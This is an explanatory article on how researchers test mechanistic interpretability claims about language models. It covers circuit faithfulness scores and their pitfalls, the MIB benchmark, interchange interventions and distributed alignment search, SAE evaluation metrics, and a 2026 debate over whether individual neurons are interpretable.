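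A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, often because the network has backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect when researchers disabled one. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to m would lower m by only 0.6. The head would seem less necessary than it is in an ordinary run, where it contributes the full 2.0.

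### When the denominator is near zero

The recovery score is unreliable if the model does about equally well on the original and contrasting prompts. Suppose m(full) = 0.25, m(contrast) = 0.20 and m(C) = 0.35 (again invented). The recovery is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0. If m(C) were 0.10, the recovery would be −2.0. The circuit differs from the model by only 0.10 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, both much less than the gap of 0.6 that gave a fairly good recovery of 0.84 in the table.

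This happens in practice when researchers score single prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports recoveries of 2.15 and −1.57 for circuits tested on individual multiple-choice questions. For the recovery of 2.15, the model's metric was −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the contrasting version, so the denominator was only 0.12.

They propose a bounded score:

NDF = 1 − min( |m(full) − m(C)| / |m(full) − m(contrast)|, 1 )

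Normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the model's metric and for falling short of it. The table's circuit still scores 0.84, but the circuit that missed by only 0.10 scores 0 because the denominator is the same. The bound keeps extreme values out of an average, but it does not make the score meaningful where the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts.

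Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined such extremes in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They measured the distance between recovery and 1, which should be near 0. For one sentence, it was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they enlarged the circuit. Prompts with extreme scores tended to have very small denominators, and the raw gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts. They conclude that most of the extreme scores come from the division, not from bad circuits. It is therefore sensible to report the raw gap beside the ratio, and to average m over the prompts before dividing.

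### What to put in place of an activation

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is not inherently neutral in a network. A component might output values around 5 on every prompt, with later layers adjusted to that level. Setting its output to 0 then removes information about the prompt and disturbs those later layers. A circuit can fail the test because of this disturbance.

Mean replacement substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, which preserves its usual level, but the average may be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, its mean is 0, which it outputs for neither kind of sentence.

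Resampling, the method in the five steps above, uses activations from another real prompt. The model can produce each replacement value, but the combination of original and replacement activations can still be impossible. Here, the activations inside the circuit indicate that "John" occurs twice, while those outside it come from a sentence with three different names, so a head that draws on both gets a mixture that no single sentence would produce.

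Mean replacement and resampling also preserve information that is constant across the prompts and delete only what varies, as Miller and colleagues explain. If every prompt is an English sentence about a gift, the components outside the circuit can still supply English grammar, so the circuit has to account only for the choice of name. With zero replacement, the same circuit would have to account for the grammar as well, which is a harder task.

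Less commonly, researchers add random noise to the input or use "optimal" replacement, which means learning constants that keep the output as close as possible to the intact model's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results with noise depend heavily on how much is added.

The choice of replacement can decide whether a circuit passes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a recovery of 0.96 for the published Mary and John circuit with means, 0.91 with learned constants and 0.64 with resampling. By the 85% convention, the circuit is faithful with means or learned constants but not with resampling.

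The choice can also change which of two circuits scores higher, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) gives this as one reason why scores from different papers are not comparable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a small transformer had to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. With means, a circuit found by hand had a recovery score of 1.02, and one found by ACDC, an automated method, had a score of 0.73. With resampling, the score of the circuit found by hand fell to 0.77 and that of the ACDC circuit rose to 0.92.

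Resampling seems the best default when the claim concerns a specific difference between prompts, because the researcher controls that difference. But the results still depend on the prompts chosen, and if a circuit passes with only one kind of replacement, the claim about it should be limited accordingly.

### A common benchmark: MIB

If every team chooses its own task, prompts and replacement, nobody can tell whether a new method for finding circuits is better than an old one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardizes these choices. It has one track for locating circuits and another for locating variables inside activations.

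The circuit track has four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** the Mary and John task, with 40,000 sentences.
- **Arithmetic:** addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with about 75,000 questions.
- **Multiple choice:** 260 questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt itself contains the answer.
- **ARC:** school science questions, in an easy set of about 5,000 and a harder set of about 2,500.

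The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. GPT-2 small, for instance, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Each prompt comes with fixed contrasting prompts. A private test set helps prevent teams from tuning their methods to the answers. For IOI, this set uses names and objects that do not appear in the training data.

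A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. Let f(k) be the recovery of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. MIB summarises the results in two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's, so 0 is best. The difference matters when a circuit outperforms the model, which can happen if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose f is 0.6 for half of the range of circuit sizes and 1.4 for the other half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, but CMD is 0.4.

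Small circuits are the easiest to understand, but they have little influence on either score because circuits with up to 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the range of k. Suppose a method's circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with fewer than 3% of the connections and all of it with more. Its CMD would be about 0.03, which is an excellent score on MIB. But 3% of the connections in GPT-2 small is nearly 1,000, which may be too many for anyone to understand.

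Mueller and colleagues compared several methods. Exact edge patching is slow because it replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which indicate how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the contrasting prompt and the original. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, did best overall, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 across pairs of model and task. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7 on all of them. Circuits made of connections did better than circuits made of whole components.

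Circuit-finding methods did better on MIB when they replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts than when they used means or learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB evaluates circuits with the same kind of replacement. The result is therefore weak evidence that contrasting prompts reveal the true mechanism better.

### What later entries added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

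The averaging method reached the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. The method that discarded inconsistent connections generally had the best (lowest) CMD, but the improvements were small because the older methods already scored 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI. It did badly on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The path method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. Many results are missing because teams did not run every method on every model.

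Several papers in 2026 used MIB to test new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that its method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that scored comparably to EAP and EAP-IG in tests that partly used MIB's prompts.

*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its method, JunTALearner, with MAttr on twelve pairs of model and task. CPR and CMD favor different methods. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits performed better than the full model. JunTALearner's circuits matched the model more closely. Summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JunTALearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. A developer who wants to find the components that help with a task might still prefer MAttr, but it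 is the worse choice for someone who wants an account of what the model does.

MIB tests only whether a method finds the right parts, so a list of the right 26 heads would score well even if the researcher had misunderstood what every head does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this type do not test explanations of what each part does, and it offers a benchmark for such explanations.

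### Models with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers can only compare a proposed circuit's outputs with the model's. They can check directly whether a method finds the right connections if they build a model whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of "semi-synthetic" transformers, each of which implements a specified circuit.

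Mueller and colleagues added a model of this kind to MIB because they did not know what the best or worst possible recovery scores would be in a real network. They trained it to perform IOI with a known circuit. The score is the AUROC over connections, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The table shows this score beside the CMD for the same task in two ordinary models.

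| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | CMD, Qwen (0 is best) | AUROC, known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD in GPT-2 small but tends to rank the true connections of the known circuit below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results: they could run it on only a few examples, and it measures each connection separately, although connections often work together. The table shows that a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. It does not prove that a circuit with a good CMD can be wrong, because the two results come from different models. No entry in the 2025 competition has a score on the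 known circuit, so the competition did not establish whether its gains in CMD reflect better recovery of mechanisms.

Even for a "known" circuit, the set of connections depends on how the circuit is written down. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted InterpBench's circuits into sets of connections. For one task, the published diagram had 30 connections, but they needed 587 to reproduce what the specified components compute. A method that returned only the 30 in the diagram would have missed part of the mechanism.

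The bigger drawback is that constructed models may be easier to interpret than real ones. Training on ordinary text produces redundant and overlapping mechanisms that nobody specified, and a method that works on a clean circuit may still fail on these. Geng and colleagues found more evaluation errors in ordinary language models than in InterpBench, although the tasks also differed. Failure on a known circuit is therefore strong evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds still needs to be tested on ordinary models.

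### When the score favours the worse circuit

All automated methods depend on a score to rank circuits. Geng and colleagues asked how often that score ranks the worse circuit higher. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage.

They used four tasks with circuits from published studies: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a year with one later than the year in the prompt), the Python documentation task and the prediction of letters in acronyms. They added ten InterpBench tasks. For each circuit they computed two quantities:

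- **F, the faithfulness score.** On 100 validation prompts, they measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the intact model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They did this with resampled, mean and zero replacements. A higher F means a closer match.
- **Q, the held-out criterion.** On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including its mistakes. (For Greater-Than, they counted valid completions instead.) For Q they always used resampling, with three different source prompts for each test prompt.

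A pair of circuits is "misranked" if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used no discovery method but took a known or published circuit and replaced some of its parts with the same number from outside it. In the second, they ran four automated methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep) 30 times on each task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks with ordinary language models.

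| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

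Among circuits found by the automated methods, F with resampling scored the circuit with the lower Q as better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of the untied pairs, so F with resampling is informative but far from reliable. F with zeros did no better than chance on Greater-Than.

On InterpBench, the misranking rates for edited circuits ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling, 1.1% to 21.6% with mean replacement and 8.4% to 70.2% with zero replacement. On one of these tasks, zero replacement gave edited circuits a higher F than the known circuit in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the known circuit did. Two other common faithfulness measures, based on logit differences and probability differences, misranked the automated circuits at broadly similar rates.

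The size of the mistakes matters as much as their frequency. For the automated circuits in the table, the average loss in Q from a misranking under resampling was only 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points. On IOI, one point is three answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three sources each). Many of these pairs are close to ties, and new prompts might reverse their order. Geng and colleagues counted misrankings without setting a minimum gap. With zeros, the losses can be too large to dismiss as near ties. Among edited circuits on the four tasks, the median loss was 14 points with zeros and 1 point with resampling.

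Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The retained parts receive replaced signals, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it matches the model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the gap in Q was at least 0.5 points and the misranking occurred on both sets of prompts. Signals were replaced by resampling in half of the pairs, with means in a quarter and with zeros in a quarter. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and checked whether F now favoured the circuit with the higher Q.

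It did in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the restorable groups of connections, typically a single group, was enough to reverse the ranking.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the misrankings, since the circuits themselves did not change. But the 96% figure does not estimate the share of all misrankings that have this cause, because Geng and colleagues chose persistent cases and tried up to 50 random restorations on each. They counted a case as repaired if any restoration worked on both sets of prompts. With that many attempts, some rankings might flip whatever the cause. The figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of correct rankings the same search could overturn. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may give a circuit information that it could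 not compute itself.

### Is the held-out criterion a fair judge?

In this study, "worse" means "lower Q", but Q also depends on resampling, which is the weakness the study attributes to F. If replaced signals can distort F, they can also distort Q, and the 49 repaired resampling cases suggest that resampling does cause such distortion. In some of the misrankings, F may therefore have been right and Q wrong.

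The choice of judge also affects the comparison between replacements. Q uses resampling, so some of the advantage of F with resampling in the table must come from using the same type of replacement as the judge. A judge based on means might make mean replacement look better. The high rates for zeros show that zeros and resampling often disagree. There are independent reasons to distrust zeros, but the table alone cannot show which is right.

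F and Q also measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives 90% and 10%. A's probabilities are almost identical to the model's (a KL divergence of 0.0008, against 0.49 for B), but only B makes "Mary" the more likely answer, as the model does. A therefore scores better on F and B scores better on Q, though B is not obviously the better account of the model.

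Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that it gives sensible results on the circuits they know best. InterpBench's known circuits agree with their models on 97% to 100% of answers, and the published IOI circuit on 99%. Agreement fell to 48% when they replaced three quarters of the IOI circuit's connections, so Q does detect serious damage. It is less convincing for fine distinctions. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit has a Q of 97.8%, while the circuits that EAP-IG found average 100%, so Q ranks them above the true circuit. On the Python task, the published circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time, so the comparison there is between poor circuits. Geng and colleagues say that the failure they have shown is in ranking circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism.

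When a model seldom makes mistakes, a circuit can also agree with it closely while failing to reproduce most of those mistakes. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on Zhang and colleagues' test set of 26,000 IOI sentences, so a circuit that always gave the correct name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues scored the model's correct answers and errors separately, using means, the published circuit matched 99.5% of the correct answers but only 15.2% of the errors.

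Reporting these two rates separately improves on Q with little extra work, and it can guide repairs to the circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors if restored, and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On the large test set, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Random additions of the same size did worse. The original circuit had captured how the model succeeds at the task but left out much of what makes the model choose the wrong name.

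## Test whether a feature stands for the variable claimed

A researcher can find the right parts of a network and still be wrong about what they represent. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one group of its activations holds the sum of the first two. A probe cannot show that later layers use the sum. Ablating the group would ruin the answer if the network needed what the group held, whether or not that was the sum.

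An interchange intervention tests the claim more directly. The researcher copies the activations said to hold the variable from one run into another and checks whether the output changes exactly as it should if the claim is true.

### Swap one variable and predict the answer

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that computes x + y + z. The claim is a small high-level model that first computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z. Let L be the place in the network that supposedly holds s.

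1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It returns 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at L.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite L with the saved activations.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. The source gives s = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the high-level model agree after the swap. The swap is ordinary activation patching, but here the high-level model has to predict the network's new answer, whereas a circuit test measures only how well the original answer is preserved.

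A pair of inputs can distinguish between hypotheses only if they predict different answers for it. In the example, each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so copying any two of them raises the total by 6. The network would therefore return 12 even if L held y + z. With the source (7, 5, 4), each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
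|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| y | 9 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

Even with the better source, swapping all of L also gives 15 if L holds x and y separately and a later layer adds them. To distinguish this from L holding the sum, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of L that holds x alone. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison in a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It defines five possible states (all three numbers separate, each of the three pairs summed, and everything summed) and measures IIA for each, layer by layer.

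Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a harder task, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a generator that combines words and phrases in a tree of logical steps, so the correct intermediate results were known. A classifier based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test items right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. Using swaps, they found that the BERT classifier partly followed the tree, but they found no such structure in the LSTM.

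### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can assign a separate group of the network's parts to each high-level variable, so that changing a group has the same effect as changing its variable. Parts that correspond to nothing in the high-level model go into a leftover group. In the adding example, the condition for s is

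network output (base, L set to its value for the source) = high-level output (base, s set to its value for the source)

for every base and source. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a researcher could check them all. For a language model, researchers have to sample.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For instance, the hundreds of numbers at L merge into the variable s, and all the slightly different activations that lead to the same behaviour merge into the value 9.

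The high-level model can therefore be much simpler than the network's wiring. In a densely connected network, information about z may well reach L, where a probe might find it. But Geiger and colleagues point out that z plays no causal role at L if swapping L never carries z over into the answer.

Perfect agreement is rare, so in practice interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is used to measure how closely the high-level model approximates the network. An average score of 80% doesn't show whether the claim is right on four fifths of the inputs and wrong on an identifiable remainder, or whether the network does something else that usually gives the same result. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the high-level model is the only correct one, since several algorithms can be abstractions of the same network.

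### Searching for the right directions

So far L has been a known set of neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons and store other things in the same ones. Suppose the activation at L is (s + u, s − u), where u is an unrelated quantity, and later layers recover s by averaging the two numbers. The base activation is (4, 2), with s = 3 and u = 1, and the source activation is (13, 5), with s = 9 and u = 4.

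Copying only the first number gives (13, 2), whose average is 7.5, and copying only the second gives (4, 5), whose average is 4.5. Neither makes s equal to 9. Copying both numbers does, but it also changes u. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (10, 8), which has an average of 9 and leaves u at 1.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the network stays frozen while the method learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention is

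h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_source − h)

which replaces the part of the base activation h that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R until the network's outputs after a swap match the high-level model's as closely as possible. The researcher chooses the layer, the token position and k.

Because DAS trains on the same kind of agreement that IIA measures, a high score might reflect the search and not the network. This problem can be severe because the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map from activations to variables, not only linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex.

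If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network does little more than store inputs and produce outputs.

Their experiments support this. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% IIA on the Mary and John task in untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, an earlier study using DAS had found the first layer easier to match than later ones. That difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

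The proof does not apply when the search is restricted to linear maps, as in standard DAS. But this restriction assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Researchers therefore risk missing a real variable if they keep the restriction, or "finding" one that isn't there if they drop it. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to choose, but they do find that simpler maps are enough for a perfect score as a model trains. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to report the map's complexity next to its IIA, along with the score that the same search gets on an untrained copy of the network.

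Linear searches are not entirely safe either: the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found was a linear one.

### MIB's causal variable track

MIB, which also compares circuits, has a second track that uses interchange interventions to compare methods for locating variables. Each method must specify a location in the model, a transformation of the activations there, and the features that hold a given variable. For example, the variable might be the carry in two-digit addition. The base prompt is "17+25=", where 7 + 5 produces a carry of 1, and the source prompt is "30+47=", where the carry is 0. If the chosen features hold the carry, replacing their values in the base run with those from the source run should change the answer from 42 to 32.

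In the multiple-choice tasks, the track separates the position of the right option from the letter the model outputs. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D, while the source question has options Q to T and the answer is R, the second option. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output B, the second option of the base question, while swapping in the source's output letter should make it output R.

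Mueller and colleagues compared five approaches. The crudest swaps the whole activation vector. Three others break the vector into parts and learn which parts to swap. One uses the vector's standard dimensions, one its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and one the features of a publicly available SAE. The fifth, DAS, learns its own directions for each variable. The table shows IIA in per cent for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

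| Variable | DAS | Standard dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: output letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Colour questions: position | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Addition: carry | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
| City: continent | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
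| City: country | 57 (67) | 50 (64) | 48 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 53 (57) | 52 (56) | 46 (56) |

DAS had the best average almost everywhere, partly because it is the only one of the five methods that constructs its features for the variable under test. The comparison between SAE features and standard dimensions is fairer, since the same procedure selected both. SAE features had a lower average than standard dimensions in 14 of the 16 pairs of variable and model with IIA scores, tied in one and led by one point in the other. Their largest deficit was 14 points.

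Mueller and colleagues call the standard dimensions "neurons", but most of them are entries in the running list of numbers passed between layers. The term usually means the hidden units inside an MLP, which are also the subject of the 2026 dispute described below. The Mueller result is therefore evidence against using SAEs to locate these variables, but it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

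Swapping the whole vector reached 100% for the output letter at the best layer. The activation at such a layer already determines the answer, so copying all of it can produce a perfect score without isolating a variable. The position is a harder test because it requires separating two things stored together.

None of the methods found the carry. The Gemma-2 scores are at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 are only slightly encouraging (66% for DAS at its best layer). The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot pick out. A low IIA is consistent with both explanations. The scores also cover only cases where the model answers both the base and the source correctly, so they do not show how errors arise.

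In the 2025 competition based on MIB, one team entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear steps during training. Arad and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1 the simpler one raised the average for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, for its country from 58% to 70% and for its language from 63% to 72%, but did not help with the carry. They cite Sutter and colleagues' result as a reason for caution and ask for more controls to show that the variable is in the model and not in the trained map. The team used the non-linear steps only in training, which may reduce this risk, but an untrained model would be an easy control to add.

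### Change one attribute and leave the others alone

The city variables come from RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. Unlike a simple steering test, RAVEL requires the intervention to change one attribute of a thing without changing its others.

If Paris is the base and Tokyo is the source, swapping the continent features should make the model complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. A direction that changes all of Paris's attributes to Tokyo's passes the continent check but fails the language check.

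In MIB's version, half of the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. The scores are easy to misread because a method that changes everything gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, which gives it about 50%. A method that changes nothing also scores about 50%. DAS's average of 57% for country in Gemma-2 is therefore only a little better than useless, and even the 67% at its best layer is modest. Reporting the two halves separately would be more informative.

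Country may also be an unfair target. In RAVEL's high-level model, a city's country, continent and language don't depend on one another. If a language model instead infers the continent from the country, then changing the country should also change the continent, but the benchmark will count this as a failure. The low score could then be due to an error in the high-level model rather than a fault in the features.

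### Which SAE scores bear on faithfulness

Most papers on sparse autoencoders do not start from a named variable. They report how well the SAE rebuilds the activations it was trained on. One score is the unexplained variance:

Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

Another score, loss recovered, measures how much worse the model predicts without the missing part. The researcher feeds ĥ to the later layers in place of h and measures the loss, a penalty for bad predictions of the next token. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the SAE in place and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The loss recovered is then (12.0 − 3.3) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 97%.

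That 97% is high largely because of the baseline. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. If replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 7.0, the same SAE would recover 93% of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a forum thread, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that converting loss into compute is hard to do well and that he usually reports the plain change in loss. That change is 0.3 in the example and is hard to misread.

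Neither score shows that the features are the model's own units, because the blended features described earlier give exactly the same ĥ and therefore the same scores. Loss recovered shows whether the rebuilt activations preserve what the model needs, but it measures the reconstruction as a whole, not individual features.

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, adds tests of the features themselves. Its tasks support quite different claims.

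| Measure | What it checks | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | How much of the activations the SAE fails to rebuild | Reconstruction |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts from the rebuilt activations | Reconstruction of what the model uses |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to classify a concept | Association with the concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature stays silent where a narrower one takes over | Association without hidden gaps |
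| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts where a feature is active | A usable label |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue | An effect on the classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting a concept's features harms only that concept's classifier | An effect on the classifier |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous knowledge but little else | An effect on the model's behaviour |
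| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one attribute and no other | The features' role in the model's answers |

The two tasks with classifiers are easy to overrate because they involve an intervention but measure only the accuracy of a separate classifier that reads the edited activations. The model's own later layers might respond differently or not at all. Only unlearning and RAVEL measure what single features do to the model's answers, and only RAVEL tests whether the answer changes to a specific predicted value. An SAE with excellent reconstruction and sparse probing scores could still fail RAVEL.

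### The 2026 dispute over neurons

The poor performance of SAE features against plain dimensions raises the question of whether they are needed. Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, which they attributed to superposition. Anthropic's 2023 work on dictionary learning argued that the neuron is therefore not a natural unit for human understanding.

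Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

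According to Cammarata, much of what looked like a mixture developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the combination was arbitrary.

The essay also revisits the main historical evidence for superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons were thought to read it back out. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, while keeping its size and data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

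The central question in the dispute is whether later parts of a network read combinations of neurons as units. If they do, individual neurons are the wrong place to look, however readable they seem. Cammarata's point about the car circuit bears directly on this question, but it concerns only one circuit in an image model. The 90% figure is not evidence either way, because it measures how coherent a neuron's job looks to whoever is judging. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

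A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), used interventions rather than judgements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. The study also tested written descriptions of neurons, which is a separate question.

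The result about weak activations shows that few neurons matter much for any one token, but not that each of those neurons has a single meaning. The result may also depend on the model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a readable explanation of one prediction even if each neuron is interpretable.

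inneratom-ai also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left one block of neurons, which is active on every token, out of the cuts. With that block counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons and not 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the number needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. Whether this holds for the model Tigges and colleagues studied is still open.

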